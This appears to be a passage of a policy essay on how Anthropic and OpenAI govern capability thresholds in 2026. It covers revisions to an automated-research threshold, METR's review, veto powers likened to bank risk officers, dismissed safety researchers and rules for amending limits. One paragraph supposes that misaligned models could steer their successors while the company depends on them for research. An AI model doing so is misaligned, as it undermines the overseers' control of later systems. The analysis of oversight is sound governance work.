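| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), 8 July | As in April, except that progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic observed before AI contributed significantly |

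The April and July versions add the requirement that automation plausibly caused much of the doubling. They also define doubling as making two years of ordinary progress in one. If ordinary progress multiplies the effective scale of AI by 9 in a year, doubled progress multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81.

The April version changed the comparison from a fixed period in the past to a hypothetical present in which AI does not help with research. This makes the threshold harder to meet if the company would now be progressing faster even without AI's help, for example because it has hired many more people and bought far more computing power since 2024. It makes the threshold easier to meet if good ideas have become scarce and progress without AI would be slower. The April version was easier to meet in another respect, because it counted progress that Anthropic expects but has not yet made.

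Suppose the best models gained at most 10 points a year on some measure of ability before AI helped much. New ideas then become harder to find, so the gain would now be only 6 points a year without AI, but with AI it is 13. The threshold is met under the April version because 13 is more than twice 6. It is not met under the July version, which also requires the gain to reach twice the earlier maximum of 10, or 20 points.

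Anthropic said it wanted to exclude this situation. It argued that if overall progress is steady or slowing, the trend may well continue, with AI's help only offsetting whatever else is slowing research down. The threshold was supposed to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, but Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July version also requires that a continued trend "seems likely" to bring even greater acceleration, whereas the April version required only that it "could".

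Anthropic's argument is reasonable on speed. But a company making 13 points of progress when its people would make only 6 without AI depends on its models for more than half of its research. If those models were misaligned, they would have many chances to influence their successors, even if the overall pace stayed steady. Anthropic has a separate threshold for sabotage, which covers part of this danger. The offsetting could also end suddenly, for example if a shortage of computing power had been slowing research and then eased.

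The July change made the threshold harder to meet. Any progress that satisfies the July version also satisfies the April one, but not vice versa. Outsiders also can't apply the new comparison with confidence, because the policy gives no figure for the fastest earlier rate and specifies only that it must have lasted for at least three generations of models.

### The evidence from July

Anthropic's August Risk Report assessed its models as of 15 July, a week after the new version took effect and 30 days before the report was published. The same revision allowed Risk Reports to describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication.

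In that report the company found that its models did not meet the threshold. According to an article carried by the stockbroker Webull, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems. AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, though the company did not yet believe it had doubled the pace. It rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy for its models. ai.rud.is also noted the drop in confidence.

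In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR had likewise accepted Anthropic's risk estimate but found that the February report did not adequately support it.

METR had much more evidence this time, because Anthropic gave it extensive non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain too.

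The main estimate was public. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarised it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounted for most of the increase. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

Those two findings allow a rough check of the April version. At METR's central estimate, the rate of progress has doubled, say from 1 to 2. If AI accounts for just over half of that increase, the rate without AI would be about 1.5, and 2 is only 1.33 times as much. The April threshold is met only if the rate without AI would be 1 or lower, which means that AI caused all of the acceleration or was also making up for a slowdown elsewhere. At the top of METR's range, where the rate has tripled, AI would need to account for at least three-quarters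 of the increase.

| Version | Result on the evidence about July |
|---|---|
| 3.0 (February) | Uncertain, and possibly met if progress in 2018 to 2024 was slower than in METR's comparison period |
| 3.1 (April) | Probably not met on observed progress, but within METR's range |
| 3.4 (July) | No more likely to be met than under 3.1 |

The February version is the hardest to apply. METR did not compare recent progress with the years from 2018 to 2024. The original wording could also refer to researchers' productivity. In that case, Anthropic's belief that its work was not yet going twice as fast would suggest that it had not reached the threshold. The whole comparison is rough because METR's estimate includes about three months after July, and researchers were already using AI during its baseline period.

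Anthropic's own estimate of the speed-up was below the April standard as well, so the company may not have needed the July revision to report in August that the threshold had not been met. This weakens the most suspicious interpretation of the revision. The new wording would have changed the result only if AI had made research at least twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, while overall progress remained less than twice the fastest earlier rate. METR's range does not exclude this. The revision therefore gave Anthropic a second reason to reach the same finding if its estimate turned out to be too low.

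### From "not met" to "met" in four months

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn and had to describe its business to investors. In its filing at the start of November, it stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the redacted evidence. Writing in a personal capacity on 6 November, the day after METR published, Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

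Cotra's reading rests mainly on comparing progress with the fastest earlier rate, and METR's central estimate is that progress has doubled relative to that rate. Anthropic must also find that progress is twice what it would now expect without AI. This second test is harder to meet if extra staff and computing power have sped up research by themselves. The public evidence therefore makes it plausible, but not certain, that the threshold has been crossed.

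Anthropic then told investors in a 10 November filing that it had met the threshold. As Zinner reported, the statement was based partly on future models, a basis the policy has allowed since April. A declaration based on expected models does not imply that the August finding was wrong. But Anthropic changed its public position within eight days, and METR's assessment appeared in between, so anyone who had relied on the word "imminently" had little time to react.

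In August, thezvi had predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He expected the company to act as though a model had crossed the threshold if the model technically fell short but was obviously dangerous in the way the rule was meant to detect.

The July revision fits the first half of that prediction, because Anthropic excluded in advance a way of crossing the threshold that it considered harmless. The November declaration doesn't fit, because Anthropic could have waited until the expected models existed, as a company trying to avoid the threshold would have done.

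Anthropic may have given up little by making the declaration, though. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a filing, so Anthropic had a reason to be candid there that it doesn't have in a voluntary policy. A company selling shares also has no obvious commercial reason to hide that its products are speeding up its own research. And it is easier to be honest about a threshold after removing most of its consequences, as some defenders of the February rewrite had predicted.

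### What the companies had to do

| | OpenAI: Critical cyber capability | Anthropic: automated research |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy required | A halt until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard; sufficient safeguards during development and before release | External review of a heavily redacted Risk Report on a model that crosses the threshold; delay only in certain competitive situations |
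| What the company did | Paused some work on Astra, held back its largest run, added monitoring and restricted some abilities at launch | Told investors; gave METR extensive access; later delayed training and paused general releases |
| What it decided for itself | What counts as a Critical standard, which work to pause, when the safeguards were sufficient | Whether it had crossed, how large the redactions were, whether it had a clear lead |

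Anthropic's table of thresholds also lists what the company "will" do at this level. The list includes security projects, development records, alignment tests, and internal attacks on the company's safeguards that find more weaknesses than its public reward scheme does. These would be valuable, but a footnote describes the list as a summary of plans from elsewhere in the policy, and many of those plans belong to the roadmap, whose goals are not hard commitments. The table sets no deadlines for this work and doesn't require Anthropic to finish it before training a more capable model.

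The duty to obtain an external review is firmer, but it has a gap. It applies when a Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk. Since April, however, Anthropic has defined the threshold mainly by the pace of progress, which is not a property of any single model. If Anthropic met the threshold because of models it expects to build, it could argue that no existing model has crossed it and that the duty begins only when those models arrive. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy, would settle the question.

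METR's review of the August report suggests that Anthropic may not use this argument. Anthropic's finding that its models were below the threshold did not trigger a mandatory review, but METR was still able to publish a less favourable conclusion than Anthropic's. METR reviewed only one section of the report, whereas a full review has to cover all of them.

Unlike the external review requirement, the duty to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead also covers a model that it "will imminently develop". A declaration based on expected models is therefore enough to raise the question of whether Anthropic had to delay. Anthropic delayed training and paused general releases at the end of November, but it probably did so voluntarily, because clear evidence of a safe lead would be hard to find.

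In its next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, Anthropic will have to discuss whether its models have crossed the threshold. If it concludes that one has and redacts the report heavily, it must give external reviewers a nearly complete copy and ask them to comment within 30 days. The policy lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, and any model development or release plans that depend on it, before the reviewers finish.

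## Who inside the company can refuse

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can approve a Risk Report before the outside reviewers finish reading it. At that point, only those two can hold the model back. The chief executive is responsible for revenue as well as safety. The officer's job is closer to that of a bank's chief risk officer, and some bank risk officers have foreseen problems and objected, but their banks carried on.

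### What gives an objection force

Suppose the invented bank's chief risk officer tells the head of trading that the bond desk can't go above £8 million. If the officer can only advise, the desk may go to £9 million anyway, but if the officer can refuse, the head of trading has to appeal. A chief executive who has promised shareholders more trading income is a poor judge of that appeal, so the officer needs direct access to the board. The unnamed bank that refused to raise its VaR limit at the height of the financial crisis had such access, since the chair of its risk committee spoke to the chief risk officer every week.

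Pay can discourage a risk officer from refusing, even one who has both the authority and the access to do so. If a risk officer at an AI company owns $20 million of its shares, and postponing a model would lower the share price by 3%, refusing costs the officer $600,000. An accident would also lower the share price, which gives the officer some reason for caution, but the price reflects little of the harm to people outside the company.

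The officer also needs protection from the people whose plans the officer may have to block. If one of them can dismiss the officer, the risk of dismissal can deter a refusal even if nobody makes a threat. An officer who saw a predecessor leave after an argument will probably start fewer arguments.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for banks. Its *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2015) says the board or its risk committee should approve the chief risk officer's appointment, dismissal and pay. The officer should have no responsibility for any business that earns revenue. If a bank removes its chief risk officer, it should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. Under these rules, a chief executive can still try to get a more agreeable risk officer, but the public and the supervisor should learn of the change.

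### Lehman, HBOS and Silicon Valley Bank

Lehman Brothers had roughly 450 risk management staff. At the end of 2006, its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, argued for a smaller increase in the firm's risk limit and lost. In the third quarter of 2007, according to Financial Training Partners, Lehman replaced Antoncic with its chief financial officer, Chris O'Meara, who had no experience of risk management. The firm exceeded its new limit that same quarter and raised it again.

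The order of events suggests that Antoncic was replaced as a punishment but doesn't prove it, because the replacement came about nine months after the disagreement. It is clearer that Antoncic could not refuse, since Lehman's managers had already decided to ignore the limit on single deals and didn't need the risk department's consent. Financial Training Partners notes that Lehman paid people largely for revenue, although managers were meant to take risk into account. In the summer of 2007, after the firm had committed itself to the deals, Ian Lowitt, a senior Lehman officer, reflected that "this is why one has concentration limits", according to Valukas's testimony to the House Financial Services Committee (2010).

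Paul Moore became head of group regulatory risk at the bank HBOS in 2002, responsible for checking that executives complied with the regulator's rules. According to a memo reposted by Kamakura, he reported to the chief financial officer, who was responsible for the bank's financial results. Moore says he warned the board and its audit committee that the bank's business model was "fundamentally flawed", and that the chief executive, James Crosby, then personally fired him in November 2004. But Crosby told the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards that a routine restructuring had made the job redundant, HeraldScotland reported.

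The accountancy firm KPMG examined the dismissal in 2005 and attributed it to personality clashes, according to Crump (2012), in *KPMG faces FRC investigation over HBOS work*. Those clashes may have come from Moore's job itself, since a risk officer who keeps telling executives to slow down is likely to clash with them. KPMG was also the bank's auditor, so it had a commercial interest in keeping HBOS as a client. Reports differ on who commissioned the work. *FSA deputy chairman resigns over HBOS risk whistleblower* names the regulator, the Financial Services Authority, while other coverage names HBOS.

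The regulator's own assessment in December 2004 is better evidence. It found that HBOS's group risk function still lacked the necessary influence over the business, according to Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job*. The regulator reached this view without hindsight, almost four years before the bank failed, and the finding holds whichever account of Moore's departure is true. Keeping Moore might not have saved HBOS, though, because his job was regulatory compliance and much of the damage came from commercial property loans.

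Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months, from April 2022 until around the end of the year. During that time, the bank removed its last hedges and eased its liquidity stress test. A chief risk officer might have objected to either step. The vacancy can explain only part of what went wrong, because the bank's interest-rate breaches had begun years earlier. Still, the timing suggests that managers didn't think they had to wait for a chief risk officer's approval.

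### Whether strong risk officers reduce risk

Three failed banks can't show whether risk officers make a difference, because banks that listened to theirs and survived rarely get an official inquiry. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored the strength of risk management at more than 70 large, listed American bank holding companies for each year from 1995 to 2010.

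The score combined six facts. Four were about the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was a senior executive, whether the officer was among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with banking experience and whether it met more often than was usual. Ellul and Yerramilli measured risk mainly by the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year.

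During the crisis, banks that had higher scores beforehand had smaller falls on those days, fewer bad loans and higher profits. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower risk in the next.

A cautious bank might both appoint a powerful risk officer and make safer loans, so the officer could appear to reduce risk without having any effect. *This Time Is the Same* (2012), by Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and René Stulz, gives reason to take this possibility seriously. It found that banks whose shares did badly in the 1998 crisis also tended to do badly, and to fail more often, in the crisis that began in 2007. Something lasting about those banks, such as their culture or business model, seems to have made them fragile.

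Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with lasting differences between banks by also comparing each bank with itself over time. If a bank's risk fell after its score rose, a permanently cautious culture can't be the reason, but a change in culture could be. A board that became more cautious in 2004 might have hired a strong risk officer and cut back on property loans in the same year, and the officer would appear responsible for the effects of both. The score also treats high pay as a sign of influence regardless of what the pay depends on, so a risk officer with a huge bonus tied to profits would count as strong.

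Other studies have mixed results. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in the crisis than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive. That supports a direct line to the board, though cautious boards may be more likely to ask for one, and their caution could also explain the better returns.

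In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found that American banks which appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new, complicated derivatives. They suggested that the officers saw their job as getting the best return for a given risk, and that other managers became less careful once someone else was responsible for risk. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2021), by Stulz and three colleagues, found that setting up a risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average, even after a 2010 law required large American banks to have one. The law makes this a useful test because it applied to large banks whether or not they were already cautious.

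Together, the studies provide little evidence that creating a post or a committee makes a company safer. The results are more encouraging for officers with high rank and access to the board. Nobody has comparable data on AI companies, because they are too few and too new.

### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer signs Risk Reports with the chief executive and approves relevant decisions to develop or release models. On a plain reading, the officer can stop a release by withholding approval. But Anthropic sets out no procedure for a disagreement between the two, and its policy doesn't specify who appoints the officer, who can remove them, or what their pay may depend on. The policy describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff", so the chief executive may be able to designate somebody else.

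In October 2024 Anthropic gave the role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is much harder to push aside than Moore was. But a pause would delay a chief science officer's research, and founders usually hold a lot of shares. The Basel Committee advises banks against such double roles.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto only when a marginal risk argument plays a major role. Even then, they vote on the Risk Report, so a model released between two reports may never be submitted for their approval.

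On 29 April 2026, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy expanded the trust's role. The trustees can now request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and the company must brief them regularly. The trustees must also approve the choice of reviewers, so managers can't decide on their own who reviews their work. However, a critical review would not stop a release. The trust's power to appoint some of the directors may matter more in a serious dispute, since the board can replace the chief executive.

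Employees may also resist, if they know enough to object. Until July 2026, the policy entitled all staff with regular security clearance to the full text of each Risk Report. Now at least 200 employees must get the full text, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Those reasons are plausible, but fewer people can now check whether a redaction hides something important.

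### OpenAI's advisers and its board

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards for each model the company's framework covers, and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision. OpenAI states that its leaders can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The same leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms, choose its chair, and fund any extra safeguards. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations as "non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

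The group has some influence over procedure. It decides whether a doubtful case falls under the framework, and it can ask for deeper tests, which take time. But if it concluded that a model's safeguards were inadequate, the chief executive could still release the model without breaking any rule about who makes that decision.

OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware also include the committee's power to halt a release.

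| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Others who must approve first | Board and trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | None |
| Can step in to stop a release | The board, through its ordinary authority over the chief executive | The board and its Safety and Security Committee |
| Advises | Internal experts and, usually, trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group |
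| Informed | Board and trust, after approval | The board committee; employees can request a summary |

OpenAI gives its board a more explicit veto than Anthropic does, but a release goes ahead unless the directors use it. At Anthropic, the officer must agree first, so the model is held back if the officer does nothing. The ideal arrangement would combine the two by requiring a signature from someone the chief executive can't replace.

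Legal authority to refuse may also be weaker than it seems. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. Although the dispute was not over a capability threshold, directors who are thinking of stopping a valuable release will probably remember it.

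OpenAI has also reorganised its expert staff. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now hold these responsibilities. If specialists in separate teams each see only their own subject, the head of safety becomes the main person able to object based on all the risks together.

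### The dismissals at OpenAI

By early October 2026, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. On 9 October OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

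The researchers dispute this, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers said in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

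Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can share more than the rules allow out of real concern about safety, and a company can enforce those rules more strictly against someone inconvenient. It would help to know what the three disclosed and whether OpenAI had fired people in other departments for similar lapses, but OpenAI has published neither. The employer holds most of the evidence, as it did in Moore's case at HBOS.

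The effect on other staff depends less on the motive for the dismissals. The three wrote that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because colleagues who don't know which message to METR was the offence are safest sending METR fewer messages.

### Protection for staff who report

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, bans retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. The policy covers almost any concern about the safety of OpenAI's products, including a failure to follow the Preparedness Framework. Staff can also go to a regulator, the police or a legislator without telling the company first. But METR is none of these, and the policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct. The researchers' case therefore seems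 to depend on what OpenAI had authorised them to tell METR, which it had hired.

OpenAI treats a safety concern more lightly than suspected misconduct. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, gather documents, interview people, and provide an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, its compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. This check could confirm that the chief executive was the right person to make a decision without telling a worried employee whether the decision was dangerous. The team can pass the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee, but OpenAI doesn't consider this a formal investigation.

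Anthropic promises to investigate every report that it may have broken its scaling policy, and to update the board on these reports each quarter, whether or not they prove correct. Staff can report anonymously and choose between recipients. If the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Anthropic says a February 2026 update also let staff make informal inquiries about possible violations.

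These procedures give Anthropic's directors information that managers might prefer to keep from them, but they cover fewer kinds of complaint than OpenAI's because they concern only breaches of the policy. The February rewrite removed the promise to pause, so an employee could consider a release reckless and have no breach to report.

A company's promise not to retaliate may be hard to enforce. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. AIWI, which advises insiders at AI companies, warns that an internal policy creates an enforceable right only if it does so explicitly and the employment contract doesn't disclaim it. It also cites research finding that people who had reported internally brought over 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people probably try their manager first, so that figure doesn't show that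 internal reports are riskier than external ones.

The law gives firmer but limited protection. Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* points to protections in the European Union's AI Act and in California's AI safety law, SB 53. The Californian law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. It doesn't protect them when they talk to a private evaluator. In November, OpenAI made METR one of four outside assessors in a pilot inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol for discussions with employees, which could give the next researcher in Korbak's position an authorised way to speak to METR.

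## Rules for changing the limit

An employee or risk officer who objects to a release can appeal only to the rules in force, so the objection does little if the company can quickly rewrite them. But companies do have to rewrite some rules, because the first capability thresholds were guesses, and a company that kept them all would sometimes miss the danger it was worried about. Under OpenAI's original wording, for example, GPT-6 Astra might not have counted as critical for cyberattacks.

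A mistaken rule can also waste effort. Anthropic's public safety roadmap included a goal to check samples of its training data against Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that these checks had found nothing its existing reviews weren't already catching, so it no longer runs them routinely. A recent repeat on another sample found nothing either. This is hard to call erosion, because the company tried the measure before dropping it and published the result.

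### Telling a correction from erosion

Outsiders rarely know why a company revised a limit, but they can often answer five questions about the revision from public documents.

The easiest thing to check about a revised limit is usually whether it lets the company do something the old wording forbade. Some revisions are looser in one respect and tighter in another. When Anthropic reworded its threshold for new biological weapons in May 2026, thezvi found it reasonable to focus on whether a model can replace scarce experts, but worried that the company would overlook other ways a model could help develop such weapons.

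How close the company was to the limit also matters. A company gains little at the time by loosening a limit two years before any model could reach it, but the same change may be worth billions of dollars if its next model is about to reach it. Test results show how close a company is better than dates do, though outsiders often have only release dates.

The third question is what evidence supports the change. It should predate the discovery that the old rule would be expensive. New experiments count for more than new arguments, since people who want to loosen a rule can usually find an argument for it. The fourth question is whether anyone who approved the change stood to gain nothing from the release. The last question is what protection the company added in return. It should address the same danger, so a promise to publish more reports doesn't make up for weaker security.

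Two of Anthropic's revisions give different results.

| Test | May 2025: insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | July 2026: new wording for automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Looser | Looser |
| Nearness | Eight days before ASL-3 first applied | A week before the date on which METR thinks the threshold may already have been crossed |
| Evidence beforehand | An argument about how misuse would happen, with no estimate of the risk of theft | "Further issues that have come up in discussion" |
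| Approval | The board, after consulting the trust | The same |
| Added in return | Nothing against theft by insiders | A duty to disclose redactions, which Anthropic was already doing |

The 2025 revision looks like erosion on every test except approval. The 2026 revision looks almost as bad in the table, and it came when progress was very close to the limit. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's unredacted figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and the threshold is 2. But Anthropic had a coherent reason for the new wording, and four months later it declared the threshold met anyway. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic also leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed it. The revision was probably an honest attempt to fix a poor definition, though outsiders could not be sure of that at the time.

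A company owes the public more evidence mainly when it loosens a limit it is about to reach. The tests identify such cases but can't prove the company's motive.

### The amendment clauses in force

The companies' own rules for revising their frameworks cover some of these points.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified |
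| Who reviews it | Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board consults | Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation |
| Who approves it | The board | Chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse the decision |
| Notice | None required | None required |
| Publication | By the day the new version takes effect | Not covered by the clause |
| Record of changes | A log in the policy | Not covered by the clause, though version 2 includes a log |

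Anthropic requires more approval to change its policy than to release a model. A release normally needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The trustees have a limited role in policy changes because the board can consult them and then ignore their advice.

At OpenAI, a proposed revision to the framework goes through the same process as a release. A chief executive who wanted to release a model that the framework ruled out could therefore use the same authority to change the framework, unless the board stepped in. OpenAI also promises to review the framework at least once a year, but that promise doesn't oblige it to change anything.

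In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The document has its own section on managing changes, but OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind has been less specific in public about who may change its thresholds. When it launched its framework in May 2024, it called the framework exploratory and said it expected significant changes. It published two major revisions in 2025, each with a post explaining the main changes.

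Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI treats loosening a limit differently from tightening it. OpenAI has a fast track for its Safety Advisory Group to deal with a rapidly developing risk of severe harm. A company could similarly use a quick procedure for amendments that tighten a limit and a slow one for those that loosen it.

Anthropic's records are good but uneven. In July 2026 its policy page offered marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. The versions without comparisons include the two largest revisions, so readers have to reconstruct the biggest changes. Roughly once a year, the company also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewer can confirm that the board approved a looser threshold correctly, but doesn't assess whether loosening it was wise.

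### Anthropic's archive of changed goals

Anthropic keeps a more detailed record of changes to its roadmap. It has promised to try not to lower the roadmap's goals merely because it missed them. The roadmap page lists twelve dated updates between April and October 2026, and a companion page, *Previous goals*, gives the old wording, target date and outcome of each goal that was completed or significantly altered. Readers can therefore check how the promise has worked in practice.

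Anthropic fulfilled one promise almost three months early. It wanted an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. It tested an automated system on eight questions against three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, and the system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations.

A security project went less smoothly. Anthropic had planned to finish the first phase of a study of extreme security measures, including isolated networks, by 15 May. Ten days before, it moved the deadline to 30 September, saying that it had put the staff and resources into a broader set of security improvements. It met the new deadline and built prototypes, but admitted that it had not focused on the physical security measures in the original plan. Moving resources to more urgent security work is a good reason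 for delay. Anthropic also made the change easier to judge by announcing it before the deadline instead of making an excuse afterwards.

The retirement of the main alignment goal is more troubling. That goal included the checks on training data and thorough attempts to find flaws in Anthropic's arguments that its models are aligned. It was due on 1 October, and Anthropic retired it on 19 October, conceding that it had made those attempts "not as extensively as we had intended". The fruitless data checks justified dropping one part of the goal, but they did not justify dropping the unfinished part. The current roadmap has no dated goal for alignment, although Anthropic says it is considering which goals would work best.

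Three weeks later the company declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. The roadmap still lists systematic alignment audits as something Anthropic expects to have in place by the time AI can do such research.

Anthropic hasn't clearly broken its promise, because it promised only not to lower a goal "simply because" the company can't reach it, and it can nearly always give another reason. Mowshowitz reads the whole policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", with a roadmap the company is free to change. That is fair, but few companies publish a goal's original wording beside an admission that they fell short of it. Although the archive can't stop Anthropic from lowering a goal, it makes doing so more embarrassing.

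### Making loosening harder than tightening

A company that wants more than the fear of embarrassment to constrain it could apply stricter rules immediately and looser ones only after a notice period. If Anthropic had required 90 days' notice, its revision of 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 12 August, and the company would have had to judge Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May, by the old security standard. Staff, trustees and outsiders would also have had time to object before the change took effect.

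Waiting is expensive when the old rule is wrong. A company with a finished model that would earn $200 million a week could lose up to $2.6 billion by waiting 13 weeks. Its managers would want an exception for emergencies, and might then declare emergencies often. They could also loosen the rule long before they needed to, as Lehman did at the end of 2006.

Another safeguard is to forbid a company from applying a looser rule to any model already in training. OpenAI published its 2025 framework a day before releasing o3, so under this safeguard it would have had to assess o3 under the 2023 rules. Staff would sometimes have to run tests they considered flawed, and a company training several models might have three versions of its framework in force at once. The safeguard would also need a firm definition of when training starts. Developers often build a new model by training an old one further,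 so a company could loosen a rule and, the next day, call the next round of training a new model. Counting from the start of the underlying model's training would prevent this, but an outdated rule might then last for years.

It would be easier for a company to treat a reworded threshold like a new VaR model and report results under both versions for a year. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, already has a section on changes to the policy, including the new research threshold. Anthropic could add a paragraph there on whether it would have met the April version, which outsiders can only estimate from redacted evidence. Reporting under both versions would not stop a release, and it works badly if both are vague, because a company can interpret each in its own favour.

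Sometimes a company needs an exception rather than a new rule, as when Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late. A waiver should have an end date, after which the old limit returns without a vote. The company may then have to withdraw a product that customers rely on, and the obvious way to avoid that is to renew the waiver. Congress has raised, temporarily extended or redefined the federal debt limit at least 78 times since 1960, according to the US Treasury. A company could allow only one renewal, with board approval. But no waiver is suitable for publishing a model's weights, because the company can't get them back when the waiver expires.

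Small revisions can also add up. If a board raises a limit by 10% five times, the increases compound to about 61%, although no single one looks large. Lehman raised its limit three times in about a year, from $2.3 billion to $4.0 billion, a total increase of 74%. If the firm had capped the total at 25% in any two years, the first increase would have had to stop at about $2.9 billion, and the firm could not have raised the limit again before 2009.

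A cap of this kind can hold back a firm whose capital has grown, so limiting the increase relative to capital would make more sense. A firm could also get round the cap by changing how it measures risk, unless it rescaled the limit to match. AI companies have a more basic difficulty, because nobody can add up changes to thresholds that contain no numbers. They could instead compare each new version with both the original and the previous one, and require approval from someone outside management once the original protection was gone. Somebody would still have to judge when it was gone, which would be harder after a complete rewrite.

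All these restrictions will make managers hesitate to tighten a rule if the company can do so in a day but needs months to undo the change. The company could mark a new threshold as provisional for its first year and let the board loosen it by the ordinary procedure during that time. It would need to limit how often it could renew the provisional label, or every threshold would remain provisional.

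### How governments treat their own fiscal rules

No AI company has tried these restrictions for long enough to show whether they work. Governments have a longer record with fiscal rules, which are numerical limits on their deficits, debts or spending. They can often change these rules themselves, and they tend to want to when the rules begin to constrain them.

In 1985 the US Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set falling deficit targets and required a balanced budget by 1991. The Supreme Court struck down part of the law, and when Congress had to repair it in 1987, it also raised the 1988 target from $108 billion to $144 billion and postponed the balanced budget to 1993. The 1990 deficit was $221 billion, against a revised target of $100 billion. Congress then gave up on fixed deficit targets and relied mainly on spending limits.

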